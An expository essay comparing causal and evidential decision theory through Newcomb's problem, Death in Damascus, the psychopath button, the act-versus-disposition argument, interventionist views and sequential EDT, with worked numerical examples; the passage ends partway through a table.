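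CDT recommends keeping the thousand, since neither program can influence the other. If the first program is 1% confident that its copy will send the million, CDT values keeping at $11,000 and sending at $10,000. But the program knows that its copy will make the same choice, so it will receive a million if it sends and end up with a thousand if it keeps. CDT gives weight to outcomes in which only one of them sends the money, even though those outcomes are impossible.

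The correlation extends to everything the programs do. Either program could make a sentence appear on a whiteboard in the other's room by writing that sentence on its own whiteboard. On this view, the program controls its copy's choice in the sense that matters for deciding, even though no signal passes between the rooms. The program's act also settles what its code was always going to produce from those inputs. Anyone who thinks people can choose freely in a deterministic world already accepts that a choice can be both up to the agent and fixed in advance.

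Causal theorists can insist that sending the money is only a sign that the copy will send it too, and that whatever the copy does, keeping the thousand leaves the program $1,000 better off than sending it would. But Lewis's explanation of the riches is less convincing here, because the million comes from an agent with the same aims, reasoning in the same way about the same choice, and not from someone who rewards irrationality.

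The copies needn't be perfect. If each program assigns probability p to the other matching its choice, the calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor of accuracy p, so EDT recommends sending whenever p is above 0.5005. Intuitions may well weaken before p gets that low. Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems* says that Ahmed accepts only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems, and that neither theory's answer to them is obviously wrong.

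### Death in Damascus and the psychopath button

CDT gives a steady answer in both Newcomb's problem and the copy case, whatever one thinks of it. In Death in Damascus its answer keeps changing. Keep the earlier payoffs and a 99% reliable Death, and let q be the traveller's probability that Death is in Aleppo. Then:

- U(stay) = 10 × q
- U(flee) = 9 − 10 × q

A traveller who starts with q at 0.5 values staying at 5 and fleeing at 4, so leans towards staying. But someone who expects to stay should expect Death in Damascus, which lowers q to 0.01 and makes staying worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9. Deciding to flee then raises q to 0.99 and makes staying look much better again, so either decision gives the traveller a reason to reverse it.

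EDT avoids this problem. Death will probably be waiting in whichever city the traveller chooses, so under EDT the traveller should stay and save the fare. With the usual figures, V(stay) is 0.1 and V(flee) is −0.9.

The psychopath button makes the difficulty more vivid. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005), Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

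Some numbers show how the theories differ. Suppose Paul is 5% confident of being a psychopath, but would be 90% confident after pressing. Surviving in a world without psychopaths is worth +10, dying is worth −100, and leaving the button alone is worth 0. CDT's first calculation uses the 5%, and EDT uses the 90%:

- U(press) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = +4.5
- V(press) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89

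So CDT initially recommends pressing the button, and EDT recommends not pressing it. Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational and reports that nearly everyone agrees. Egan's other case, in which a lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, gets a more mixed reaction.

Both cases depend on the same feature of CDT that gives the intuitive answer in the smoking lesion, which is that CDT ignores what an act reveals about facts the act cannot influence. Someone with the lesion will get cancer whether or not they smoke, so ignoring the evidence does no harm. But Paul's psychopathy does harm only if he presses, so evidence that he is a psychopath bears on what pressing would cause. Cases like the smoking lesion had converted Egan to CDT, but he concluded that both theories fail and had no replacement to offer. *Egan and Agents* proposes one that keeps EDT except where the agent can tell in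 advance that the evidence from its own acts would mislead it.

James Joyce replied in defence of CDT in 2012, arguing that Paul should not act on his first calculation. Leaning towards pressing is evidence about what pressing would do, and Paul should take it into account. Joyce therefore requires a causal agent to revise its probabilities and utilities until they stop changing, and only then to act.

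Suppose that Paul has a 0.5% chance of being a psychopath if he leaves the button alone. The starting figure of 5% then implies that he is about 5% likely to press. As he becomes more likely to press, he also becomes more likely to be a psychopath, and U(press) falls. It reaches zero when he is 9.1% likely to be a psychopath and about 9.6% likely to press. At this equilibrium, CDT favours neither pressing nor leaving the button alone, so it still can't explain why pressing would be irrational.

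The traveller reaches equilibrium when Death has a 45% chance of being in Aleppo, and then values each option at 4.5. An evidential theorist will find the value of 4.5 odd. Death still catches 99% of travellers, so a large group who fled 44.9% of the time and stayed otherwise would average about −0.35.

Not all of EDT's defenders rely heavily on the button case. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, thinks the button case involves an easily overlooked link between rational choice and rational belief. Joyce's reply depends on that link and at least shows that the +4.5 need not be CDT's final evaluation.

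### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Ahmed's own counterexamples have no unstable probabilities for deliberation to correct. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses the first, in which the agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything it does. The agent must either raise its arm or leave it down, and each act places a bet on the proposition that yesterday's state of the world, together with the laws, determined that the arm would stay down.

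| | The past determined "down" | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Leave arm down | $1 | −$10 |

If the agent raises its arm, the past cannot have determined that the arm would stay down, so the agent loses $1. If it leaves the arm down, the past did determine this, and the agent wins $1. EDT therefore recommends leaving the arm down. CDT holds the probabilities of the columns fixed, because nothing the agent does now can influence the past. Raising the arm pays $9 more in each column, so CDT recommends a certain loss of $1 over a certain gain of $1. Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't change the recommendation, because raising the arm looks better by $9 at every stage.

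The second case concerns a proposed law of nature, L, which is deterministic. The agent is highly confident that L is true, and can either assert it or deny it. It cares only about saying something true. Asserting L seems the obvious choice. But on Lewis's account of "if I were to do otherwise", had the agent acted differently, the past would have been the same until just before the act, and a small violation of the laws would have made the difference. Suppose L is true and the agent is going to assert it. Had the agent denied L instead, L would have been false, so the denial would have been true. If the agent is going to deny L, then by the same reasoning an assertion would have been false. CDT therefore ranks denying L at least as high as asserting it, however confident the agent is that L is true.

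A causal theorist could reply that the past would have been slightly different and the laws the same. This reply handles both cases, but it fails for another bet that Kment describes, on what the laws and a particular past state jointly determine. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) take one of Ahmed's counterexamples to show that CDT considers too few ways in which outcomes can depend on acts, and use it to motivate functional decision theory.

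Kment keeps the idea that agents should hold fixed whatever their decision doesn't causally affect, and adds that they should evaluate each act only on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. Raising the arm is compatible only with a past that did not determine "down", so on Kment's theory raising it is worth −$1 and the agent should leave it down.

The revised theory evaluates each act by a weighted average of EDT's and CDT's results. It applies EDT on the assumption that facts outside the agent's influence determine whether the agent performs the act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. The weight on EDT's result is the probability that those facts determine whether the agent performs the act, given that they leave the act possible.

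In Newcomb's problem, Kment recommends one box to an agent who is certain of determinism and two boxes to an agent who is certain that its choice is undetermined. For an agent in between, the answer depends on its other beliefs. Suppose it thinks that it is equally likely to take one box or two, and that the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not determinism is true. One-boxing then wins if the weight on EDT exceeds about 0.1%, and a 0.3% credence in determinism is enough for that. So for many agents, Kment's repair of CDT gives up two-boxing, the recommendation that led people to CDT. Kment accepts that the usual dominance principle must be abandoned, and doesn't claim to have solved Egan's cases.

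### Price and the agent's point of view

Price's defence of EDT starts from the medical cases that seem to count most strongly against it. In an example from 1991, which *Egan and Agents* discusses, a chocolate lover called Coco learns that an early stage of migraine causes the craving for chocolate, and that eating chocolate doesn't cause migraines. As in the smoking lesion case, EDT appears to recommend abstaining.

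Price questions whether Coco should have the beliefs that produce this recommendation. The statistics describe a correlation between eating and migraines in other people. But Coco is deciding whether to eat, and to someone choosing freely, the act need not be a symptom of anything. Coco can then assign the same probability to a migraine for either act, in which case EDT recommends the chocolate. The tickle defence supports the same conclusion by assuming that the agent notices a craving, whereas Price's argument rests on what it is to deliberate about an act.

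Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, extends this into an account of causation modelled on Lewis's account of chance. Lewis held that people should normally match their confidence to the chances, so someone who knows that a coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads. But he made an exception for people who believe they have direct information about the outcome, say from a crystal ball, and let them follow that information instead.

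Price thinks Newcomb problems involve such information, except that it is conditional on what the agent does. For example, a trusted seer might say, "If you take this bet, the coin will land tails." Under Lewis's view of chance, the agent could use this information, but under his view of choice, the agent should ignore it unless taking the bet influences the coin. Price thinks these two views conflict.

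The philosopher Ned Hall had suggested treating the crystal ball as evidence that the chances themselves are strange, and Price treats causation in the same way. Price proposes that part of what we mean by "cause" is that beliefs about causes constrain the conditional probabilities an agent uses in deliberation. On this view, if an agent rationally retains a correlation between its act and the contents of the box, Newcomb's problem is a case of strange causation, and CDT and EDT no longer conflict. Price recommends taking one box in the most supernatural versions of the problem, but sides with the causal theorists in realistic cases such as Coco's.

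Price expects both sides to suspect a verbal trick, since renaming a correlation can't make an irrational act rational. The proposal has a consistent rationale, because it explains why deliberating agents should care about causes. But two-boxers who think the money was already in the box or already missing are unlikely to accept that their choice affected whether it was there.

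## The argument that the two theories answer different questions

Price tries to end the dispute by counting some correlations as a strange kind of causation. The dispute would also end if CDT and EDT answered different questions. On this view, CDT rates acts, while EDT's advice to take one box is really advice about which disposition to have. Both theories could then be right, since it may be best to have a one-boxing disposition and also best for someone with that disposition to take both boxes.

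### The argument in steps

The argument is a reconstruction. Different writers hold different parts of it, and none of those discussed below puts the parts together like this:

1. CDT compares acts while holding fixed everything the acts do not influence, including the agent's disposition and the prediction.
2. Whether the million is in the box depends on the disposition that the predictor read, and not on the act.
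3. EDT favours taking one box only because doing so is evidence of a one-boxing disposition.
4. So CDT's figures rate the act, and EDT's figures in effect rate the disposition.
5. When both theories rate the same thing, they agree.
6. So it is ill-posed to ask which theory is right about Newcomb's problem until someone says whether the question is about the act or the disposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe both theories in much the way the argument needs. Their causal agent imagines setting its act by intervention, and their evidential agent reasons that taking one box would reveal a predisposition to one-box. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also objects that CDT cuts an act off from all its inputs, so the agent's causal model leaves out its own decision function. Both works use these points to argue for functional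 decision theory, not to reconcile CDT with EDT.

The philosopher William MacAskill comes closer to the conclusion in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He uses the term "evaluative focal point" for whatever a theory evaluates, which might be an act, a character, a disposition or a set of rules. He argues that functional decision theory, as its defenders often present it, ranks decision procedures and so is "not playing the same game" as CDT or EDT. But he thinks CDT and EDT both assess acts directly, so he would reject step 4. The forum post *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) likewise holds that decision theories evaluate decisions and not desirable dispositions, a claim one commenter called tendentious. The levels argument uses MacAskill's distinction to separate CDT from EDT.

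### A model with two dispositions

A small model shows what the argument gets right. Half of all agents have a one-boxing disposition and half have a two-boxing disposition. The predictor reads the disposition correctly 99% of the time and fills the box accordingly. Agents act in character 95% of the time. The causal graph is the one from Newcomb's problem:

prediction ← disposition → act

With the usual prizes, the average payoffs are:

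| | One-boxing disposition | Two-boxing disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

CDT and EDT agree on all four of these figures, but they weight the columns differently when the agent doesn't know its own disposition.

Consider act-EDT first, which is EDT applied to the single act now open to the agent. Out of 1,000 agents with each disposition, 950 one-boxers by disposition and 50 two-boxers by disposition will take one box. So an agent who learned that it was going to take one box should be 95% confident of having the one-boxing disposition. If it learned that it was going to take both, it should be only 5% confident:

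- V(one box) = 0.95 × $990,000 + 0.05 × $10,000 = $941,000
- V(both boxes) = 0.05 × $991,000 + 0.95 × $11,000 = $60,000

Act-CDT keeps the weights at 50% for both acts, because neither act influences the disposition:

- U(one box) = 0.5 × $990,000 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $500,000
- U(both boxes) = 0.5 × $991,000 + 0.5 × $11,000 = $501,000

One-boxing is ahead by $881,000 under act-EDT. Having the one-boxing disposition is worth $980,000 more than having the two-boxing disposition, whichever act the agent performs. Taking one box makes the agent 90 percentage points more confident of having the one-boxing disposition than taking both would, and 90% of $980,000 is $882,000. Subtracting the $1,000 that a one-boxer leaves behind gives $881,000. The whole case for one-boxing therefore comes from what the act reveals about the disposition, which is the claim in step 3.

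Now suppose the agent already knows that it has the one-boxing disposition. Only the first column matters, and both theories value taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000, so they both recommend two-boxing.

Finally, suppose the agent can choose its disposition before the predictor reads it, perhaps by taking a pill. It will still act out of character 5% of the time, so the values are:

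- One-boxing disposition: 0.95 × $990,000 + 0.05 × $991,000 = $990,050
- Two-boxing disposition: 0.05 × $10,000 + 0.95 × $11,000 = $10,950

Both theories give these figures too. The forum post *Resolving Newcomb's problem perfect predictor case* makes a similar point with a player who submits a computer program instead of choosing in person. One-boxers and two-boxers would both submit a program that takes one box.

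| What the agent is choosing | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| An act, with its disposition unknown | $941,000 for one box, $60,000 for both | $500,000 for one box, $501,000 for both |
| An act, knowing it has the one-boxing disposition | $990,000 for one box, $991,000 for both | The same |
| A disposition | $990,050 for one-boxing, $10,950 for two-boxing | The same |

### Why the theories agree in two of the three cases

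When the agent knows its disposition, that knowledge screens off the act from the prediction, just as knowing the air pressure screened off the barometer's needle from the storm. Writing D for the known disposition:

P(full | one box, D) = P(full | both boxes, D) = P(full | D)

Intervening on the act also leaves the probability at P(full | D), so the two theories are using the same number.

When the agent chooses a disposition, intervening on it gives the same result as conditioning on it, because this graph has no arrows into the disposition for the intervention to cut.

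*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) gives an example in which an agent's knowledge of its own tendency has the same effect. Half of the participants take one box with a probability of 80%, and the other half with a probability of 20%. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart perfectly, and predicts each group's more common choice, will be right 80% of the time. For someone who doesn't know their group, taking one box is therefore evidence that the opaque box is full. But a participant who has settled on the 80% chance can work out that the box is full, whichever choice the random draw produces. For that person, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000 under either theory.

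An evidential theorist can generalise this result. An evidential agent may treat a causal graph as only a summary of which facts are independent of which others. If its beliefs fit such a graph, and it conditions on its act and all the act's direct causes, any remaining correlation between the act and other facts must run through the act's effects. The agent will then choose exactly as a causal agent with the same graph would, without treating causation as a basic idea. This helps answer the complaint that EDT can't distinguish a symptom from a cause.

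But the agent has to know what those direct causes are in its own case. An agent that can't observe its disposition can't condition on it, and would be wrong to assume that the correlation has gone away. Exact copies are also a problem. The two programs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma may know all their inputs, but neither knows what it will do until it finishes calculating, so their choices remain correlated.

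### Whether EDT really rates dispositions

Standard EDT rates acts. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* defines it by conditioning on the action, although versions that condition on a whole policy are also possible. The disposition matters only because the act is evidence about it. Act-EDT's figures in the model are $941,000 and $60,000, whereas they would be $990,050 and $10,950 if it rated dispositions.

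An agent that doesn't know its disposition still has to choose an act. Act-EDT recommends taking one box, act-CDT recommends taking both, and the agent can't follow both recommendations. Telling the agent that a one-boxing disposition is good to have doesn't help, because the predictor has already read the agent's disposition.

The disagreement also persists when the agent knows itself fairly well. Suppose it is initially 99% confident that it has the one-boxing disposition. Act-EDT then values taking one box at about $989,500 and taking both at about $833,200, because taking both would surprise the agent and make it doubt that it has the disposition. EDT switches to two-boxing only when the agent is more than about 99.995% confident, and few people could claim to know themselves that well.

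Neal would not count a case where participants know their own disposition as a Newcomb problem. He requires that nothing a participant knows should change the probability that the prediction is correct, given the act. But in the model, someone who knows they have the one-boxing disposition and takes both boxes should be 99% confident that the prediction was wrong. If Neal is right about what the problem requires, the theories agree in step 5 because Newcomb's problem has been replaced with a different one.

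A causal theorist can reply that the agent must have one disposition or the other, and that two-boxing is $1,000 better in either case. *Egan and Agents* proposes a similar test, in which the agent holds fixed, as a hypothesis, some feature that matters to the outcome and correlates with its acts but doesn't causally depend on them. In the model, holding each disposition fixed in turn favours two-boxing. This is the dominance argument again, with dispositions as the columns instead of the box's contents. An evidential theorist will object, as before, that the act changes how probable each column is. So the levels argument clarifies what the theories disagree about, but it doesn't show that they agree.

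A technical problem also arises if agents never act out of character. Someone who knows that they have an unfailing disposition to one-box gives two-boxing a probability of zero. Calculating P(full | both boxes, D) then requires dividing by zero, so two-boxing has no value under EDT and the two acts can't be compared. Under CDT, two-boxing still has a value of $991,000, because the calculation uses what would happen if something set the act from outside. One remedy for EDT is to suppose a small chance of acting out of character and let it shrink towards zero. The EDT value of two-boxing is $991,000 at every step, so that is a natural figure to adopt, although the agent is then relying on a chance that it believes to be zero.

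### When the correlation does not start with the disposition

The model assumes that the predictor reads the disposition itself. MacAskill points out that a predictor could use something else, such as a tendency for Scots to one-box and the English to two-box. This breaks the agreement about dispositions as well. The graph is now:

prediction ← nationality → disposition → act

Suppose that there are as many Scots as English players, that 90% of Scots and 10% of the English have the one-boxing disposition, and that the predictor identifies nationality correctly 99% of the time. A player with the one-boxing disposition is probably Scottish, so the box is 89.2% likely to be full. For a player with the two-boxing disposition, the chance is 10.8%. But a player who acquires a new disposition does not change nationality, so under CDT the chance stays at 50%. The values are:

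| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing disposition | $892,050 | $500,050 |
| Two-boxing disposition | $108,950 | $500,950 |

The theories now disagree about which disposition to have, for the same reason they disagreed about the act. They would agree about the value of being Scottish, but the agent is not choosing a nationality. Step 5 therefore needs the extra condition that whatever the agent is choosing must not share an unknown cause with the outcome.

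The smoking lesion case fails this condition because a person who got rid of the inclination to smoke would still have the lesion. If EDT's advice to abstain were about dispositions, it would be no better from a causal point of view than as advice about acts. The levels argument makes EDT look sensible in Newcomb's problem because the one-boxing disposition does lead to the million there.

In other cases, the correlation has a different source. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern describes a planet where one gene makes people short and inclined to smoke, and another makes them short and prone to lung cancer. Muggsy knows he is short. He would dislike smoking, but he would hate to get cancer. Smoking doesn't cause cancer on this planet, and the two genes are unrelated in the population as a whole. But among short people, those who lack one gene are more likely to have the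 other.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each gene is present in 10% of people, independently of the other, and that people are short if and only if they have at least one of them. The smoking gene raises the chance of smoking from 20% to 80%. Of every 1,000 people, 190 are short. Among these, 26 of the 98 smokers have the cancer gene (27%), compared with 74 of the 92 abstainers (80%). EDT can therefore recommend smoking to Muggsy, although a tendency to smoke does not protect anyone from cancer. Stern notes that Kenny Easwaran's classification of Newcomb problems by causal graph leaves out this type of case.

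*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) notes that suitable payoffs can create a Newcomb-type problem wherever causal and conditional probabilities differ, and it develops a quantum analogue. On the usual understanding of Bell's theorem, an ordinary local common cause can't explain the correlations between measurements on entangled particles, so there is no earlier disposition for the agent to know about or choose. Ahmed's bets on the past and on the laws of nature also don't need a predictor who reads a disposition.

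### Whether a decision is an intervention

Glymour and Meek give a related diagnosis in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994). They think much of the debate is misplaced, because both sides could use EDT's formula but apply it to different events, one to the act itself and the other to an intervention that brings the act about. On their account, the two sides have "a substantive difference about the causal processes at work" when someone decides.

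We can show this by adding to the disposition model a variable for intervening on the act. By definition, whether an intervention occurs is independent of the agent's disposition. If the agent conditions on intervening to take one box, it therefore remains 50% confident that the box is full. The evidential formula then gives $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, the same values as act-CDT. If the agent instead thinks that its decision is an ordinary product of its disposition, the same formula gives $941,000 for one box and $60,000 for both.

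Under the levels argument, both theories give correct answers to different questions. But for Glymour and Meek, there is a fact about whether the agent's decision is an intervention, and someone who gets that fact wrong may choose badly.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl says that agents should always see themselves as intervening when they make a genuine choice. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, disagrees. Suppose a predictor is right in every possible case. If an intervention could change the act but not the prediction, the prediction would sometimes be wrong, so the agent can't intervene. But the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it still has something to decide. Stern thinks it should use EDT's probabilities and take one box. He says the same about a predictor who is right 95% of the time and whose errors are pure chance, with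 no hidden cause. One-boxing then has an expected value of $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000, and the agent can do nothing to make itself an exception to the pattern.

Players may also be unable to intervene when a predictor's errors do have causes. Stern imagines a predictor who fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily, which players can't control. In his example of a real intervention, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. People with yellowish skin are more likely to have fatigue, because iron deficiency causes both. But Moriah's decision about her costume has nothing to do with her iron levels, so she can make her skin yellow without expecting to feel tired.

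One natural rule for an agent unsure whether it is intervening is to average the results of the two theories, weighting CDT by the agent's confidence, C, that its decision is an intervention. With a 95% accurate predictor, under this rule, the agent two-boxes only if C is above 899/900, or about 99.9%. The threshold in the disposition model is almost the same, at 881/882.

Stern rejects the averaging rule because a decision can be independent of one cause and dependent on another. Suppose that children who are obsessed with Halloween also tend to have yellowish skin, and that the obsession gets them ostracised at school. Moriah's decision may well be a symptom of such an obsession, but it is not evidence of iron deficiency. A single probability that she is intervening can't represent both facts.

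Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three objections to Glymour and Meek's proposal. The first two depend on why the predictor makes mistakes. If the disposition fully determines the act and the predictor sometimes misreads the disposition, intervention is impossible, but the agent still has a choice to make. As Schwarz points out, almost nobody thinks robots have a kind of freedom that escapes causal influence, and robots still face decisions. If the disposition doesn't fully determine the act, this might be because random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes produce a different act. These fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense, but they are not something the agent does.

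The third objection, which Schwarz credits to Stern, is that conditioning on an intervention can bring back a misleading correlation. Suppose the agent is evenly divided between two hypotheses. Under both, an intervention and a good outcome occur independently of each other. Each has a 90% chance of occurring under the first hypothesis and a 10% chance under the second. The overall chance of the good outcome is 50%. But learning that the intervention occurred makes the first hypothesis 90% likely, which raises the chance of the good outcome to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The intervention is therefore evidence of the good outcome, even though the agent is certain that it doesn't affect the outcome.

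Schwarz returns to the approach of Lewis and Skyrms and treats "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as separate causal hypotheses. The agent conditions on its ordinary act within each hypothesis, and two-boxing comes out better without the agent having to believe that it is intervening. This seems right, and it means a causal theorist can accept everything Stern says about perfect predictors and still recommend taking both boxes.

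In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock revisits Glymour and Meek's proposal. Stern describes Hitchcock as holding that people should use causal models to make explicit their causal assumptions and the question they are asking. This is close to a modest version of the levels argument, which holds that distinguishing acts from dispositions prevents confusion but doesn't settle what to do once the question is about an act.

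### Two incompatible games

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers have different games in mind. There are two ways to write the joint probability of a choice and a prediction:

- P(prediction | choice) × P(choice)
- P(choice | prediction) × P(prediction)

A one-boxer, called Fearful, treats Newcomb's problem as a game in which the predictor controls how well its predictions match the choices, and the player controls the probability of each choice. One-boxing is best in this game. A two-boxer, called Realist, treats it as a game in which the predictor controls the probability of each prediction, and the player picks a probability for each choice that can't depend on the prediction. Two-boxing is best in that game.

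Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. For example, suppose the predictor is 99% accurate whichever choice the player makes, and the player takes both boxes 75% of the time. The player then two-boxes 99.7% of the time when the predictor expects two-boxing, but only 2.9% of the time when it expects one-boxing. So the player's choice depends on the prediction, whereas Realist's game requires the two to be independent. The same conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy, which is why Wolpert and Benford call the stipulation of a perfect predictor a red herring.

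The proof is sound, but it is doubtful that evidential and causal theorists are playing these two games. Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the predictor's skill, the defining feature of the problem. Causal theorists accept that choices and predictions are correlated but deny that the correlation should affect the weights. In Fearful's game, as Wolpert and Benford acknowledge, the choice causally influences the prediction, which evidential theorists need not believe. In the disposition model, both theories use the same graph and probabilities but still recommend different acts.

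### Before and after the prediction

In *The Newcomb problem*, Burgess treats the puzzle as one about a common cause. He accepts that one-boxers can expect a better outcome than two-boxers, but argues that these expectations rest on evidence that is only hypothetical during deliberation, because the agent has not yet acted. An evidential theorist will probably be unimpressed, because EDT is meant to compare the evidence that each act would provide.

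Burgess also divides the problem into a stage before the predictor gathers its information and a stage after. In the first stage, players can still influence the prediction and should commit to one-boxing. In the second, they should take both boxes. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess compares this to the toxin puzzle, in which someone can win a fortune by intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. The prize depends on the intention, so the winner can keep it without drinking the toxin.

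Dividing the problem by time preserves much of the levels argument's appeal. In the disposition model, both theories give an agent a reason worth about $979,000 to want a one-boxing disposition before the scan. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) goes further and attributes the pull towards policies to something outside decision theory, such as cooperation with one's past self. But someone who first hears about the game after the scan can choose only an act, and the two theories still recommend different ones.

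Some philosophers deny that the stages are so separate. According to Neal, Wolfgang Spohn holds that the decision was already made before the prediction, even if the participant had never thought about the problem, because deliberating only reveals a view they already held. Viger and colleagues argue similarly that the choice is part of a process that began before the prediction. Neal replies that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. In the disposition model, someone with a one-boxing disposition who reconsiders and takes both boxes can expect to leave with $991,000.

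## When evidential theory judges an act one way and a policy another

Newcomb's problem can't show whether EDT judges acts or policies. Each policy for it contains a single act, so learning that the agent will follow the policy is the same news as learning that the agent will perform the act. To tell whether EDT judges acts or policies, we need cases in which agents choose more than once or observe something before they choose.

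### Two ways to extend EDT over time

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* applies EDT to an agent that alternates between acting and observing, and finds two natural ways to do it. The definitions use these symbols:

- a_t is the act that the agent performs at step t.
- e_t is what the agent observes straight afterwards, and u(e_t) is the utility of that observation.
- h is the history, meaning all the acts and observations before step t.
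- m is the last step of the agent's life.
- π is a policy, which assigns an act to every possible history.
- μ is the agent's probability model, which covers its own future acts as well as the rest of the world.

The *action-evidential value* of an act, for an agent that will follow π afterwards, is

V_act(h, a_t) = Σ μ(e_t | h, a_t) × [u(e_t) + V_act(h, a_t, e_t)]

The sum runs over everything the agent might observe next, weighting each observation by its probability given the history and the act. The term in square brackets is the utility of that observation plus the value of the rest of the agent's life, which comes from applying the formula again to the next act that π assigns. The value is zero after step m, so one can compute the values backwards from there.

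The *policy-evidential value* differs in one place:

V_pol(h, a_t) = Σ μ(e_t | h, a_t, π_{t+1:m}) × [u(e_t) + V_pol(h, a_t, e_t)]

The extra term, π_{t+1:m}, is the proposition that all the agent's acts from step t+1 to step m will agree with π. The agent now treats its later acts as evidence about what it will observe next. The first formula is act-EDT applied one step at a time, and the second is future-policy EDT. Everitt and colleagues describe the difference as updating on "what I do next" or on "the kind of agent I am". At the last step there are no later acts to condition on, so the two formulas give the same value. They therefore also agree on Newcomb's problem, which has only one step.

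Both versions also require the policy to be time-consistent, meaning the agent must still prefer each act in the policy when the time comes to perform it. Otherwise an agent who dislikes rain could plan to do something wildly out of character on rainy days and treat the plan as evidence of dry weather. The requirement excludes most such plans, because the agent would have no reason to carry them out once it was raining.

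It doesn't exclude all of them. Suppose that rain has a 50% chance, and that the agent's model gives only a 10% chance that the agent will take the best act if it rains. On dry days, the agent is practically certain to follow the policy. Out of 100 days, its acts would then match the policy on 50 dry days and 5 rainy ones. Conditional on following the policy, the chance of rain is 5 in 55, or about 9%. Under future-policy EDT, the agent's plan to act well in the rain would therefore lower the probability of rain it uses in its decision, and it would leave its umbrella at home.

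### The kitten and the doctor

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference by adding a doctor to the toxoplasmosis problem, in which petting a kitten is evidence of having a harmful parasite. Half of all agents have the parasite. An agent can first pay a fee of 4 to a doctor, who removes any parasite before it does harm. An agent who skips the doctor may meet a kitten, and can then pet it for a gain of 1 or leave it alone. An untreated parasite always makes its host ill, for a loss of 10.

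Healthy agents always meet a kitten, but only 20% of infected agents do, and the rest fall ill straight away. Of the agents who meet a kitten, 80% of the infected and 20% of the healthy pet it. For 1,000 agents who skip the doctor, this gives:

| | Ill before meeting a kitten | Pets the kitten | Leaves the kitten alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| Healthy | 0 | 100 | 400 |

An evidential agent who meets a kitten will leave it alone, because only 20 of the 420 agents who do so have the parasite, compared with 80 of the 180 who pet it. The agent must still decide whether to see the doctor first.

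Act-EDT gives an agent who skips the doctor a 40% chance of falling ill straight away and a 60% chance of meeting a kitten. After leaving the kitten alone, the agent would have a 1 in 21 chance of illness. The value of skipping the doctor is therefore

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) ≈ −4.3

Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so the act-EDT agent goes. The calculation implies a 43% chance of illness, although half of all agents have the parasite, because it already includes some favorable evidence that the agent expects its own later acts to provide.

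Future-policy EDT conditions from the start on the plan to leave any kitten alone. Of the 600 agents who meet a kitten, 420 follow this plan. The other 400 have no kitten to pet, but in the model they still perform a second act, answering "yes" or "no", which has no effect. Half choose each answer, and the plan assigns "no", so 200 of them count as following it. That leaves 620 agents, of whom 200 fall ill straight away and 20 fall ill later. The value of skipping the doctor is now 220/620 × (−10), or about −3.5, which is better than −4, so the future-policy agent stays at home.

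This result depends on the meaningless second act. If we remove it, all 400 agents without a kitten fit the plan, since they never break it. That brings the number of agents who fit the plan to 820, of whom 420 are infected. Skipping the doctor is worth about −5.1, and the future-policy agent sees the doctor too. The plan to leave kittens alone is now slight evidence of infection, because infected agents rarely get the chance to break it.

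The intuitive argument for staying at home is that the *kind* of agent who would leave a kitten alone is probably healthy. Formalizing this argument requires conditioning on a disposition, which agents have whether or not a kitten turns up. If 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones are disposed to leave kittens alone, someone with that disposition has only a 20% chance of infection. Skipping the doctor is then worth −2, so the published recommendation still holds, but for a reason missing from the formal definition. Future-policy EDT conditions on a pattern of acts, so it can give a different answer from a theory that conditions on the disposition behind them.

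Everitt and colleagues compared the two evidential theories on five problems:

| Problem | Act-EDT | Future-policy EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box |
| Newcomb with an optional contract | Don't sign, one box | Don't sign, one box |
| Newcomb with an optional look | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box |
| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | See the doctor, don't pet | Skip the doctor, don't pet |

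The contract costs $300,000 and requires the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. An evidential agent would take one box even without it, so signing would reduce its expected winnings from $990,000 to $700,000.

In the version with an optional look, the agent can open the opaque box for free before choosing. Both theories recommend leaving it shut, but they value the alternatives differently:

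| Policy | Act-EDT | Future-policy EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
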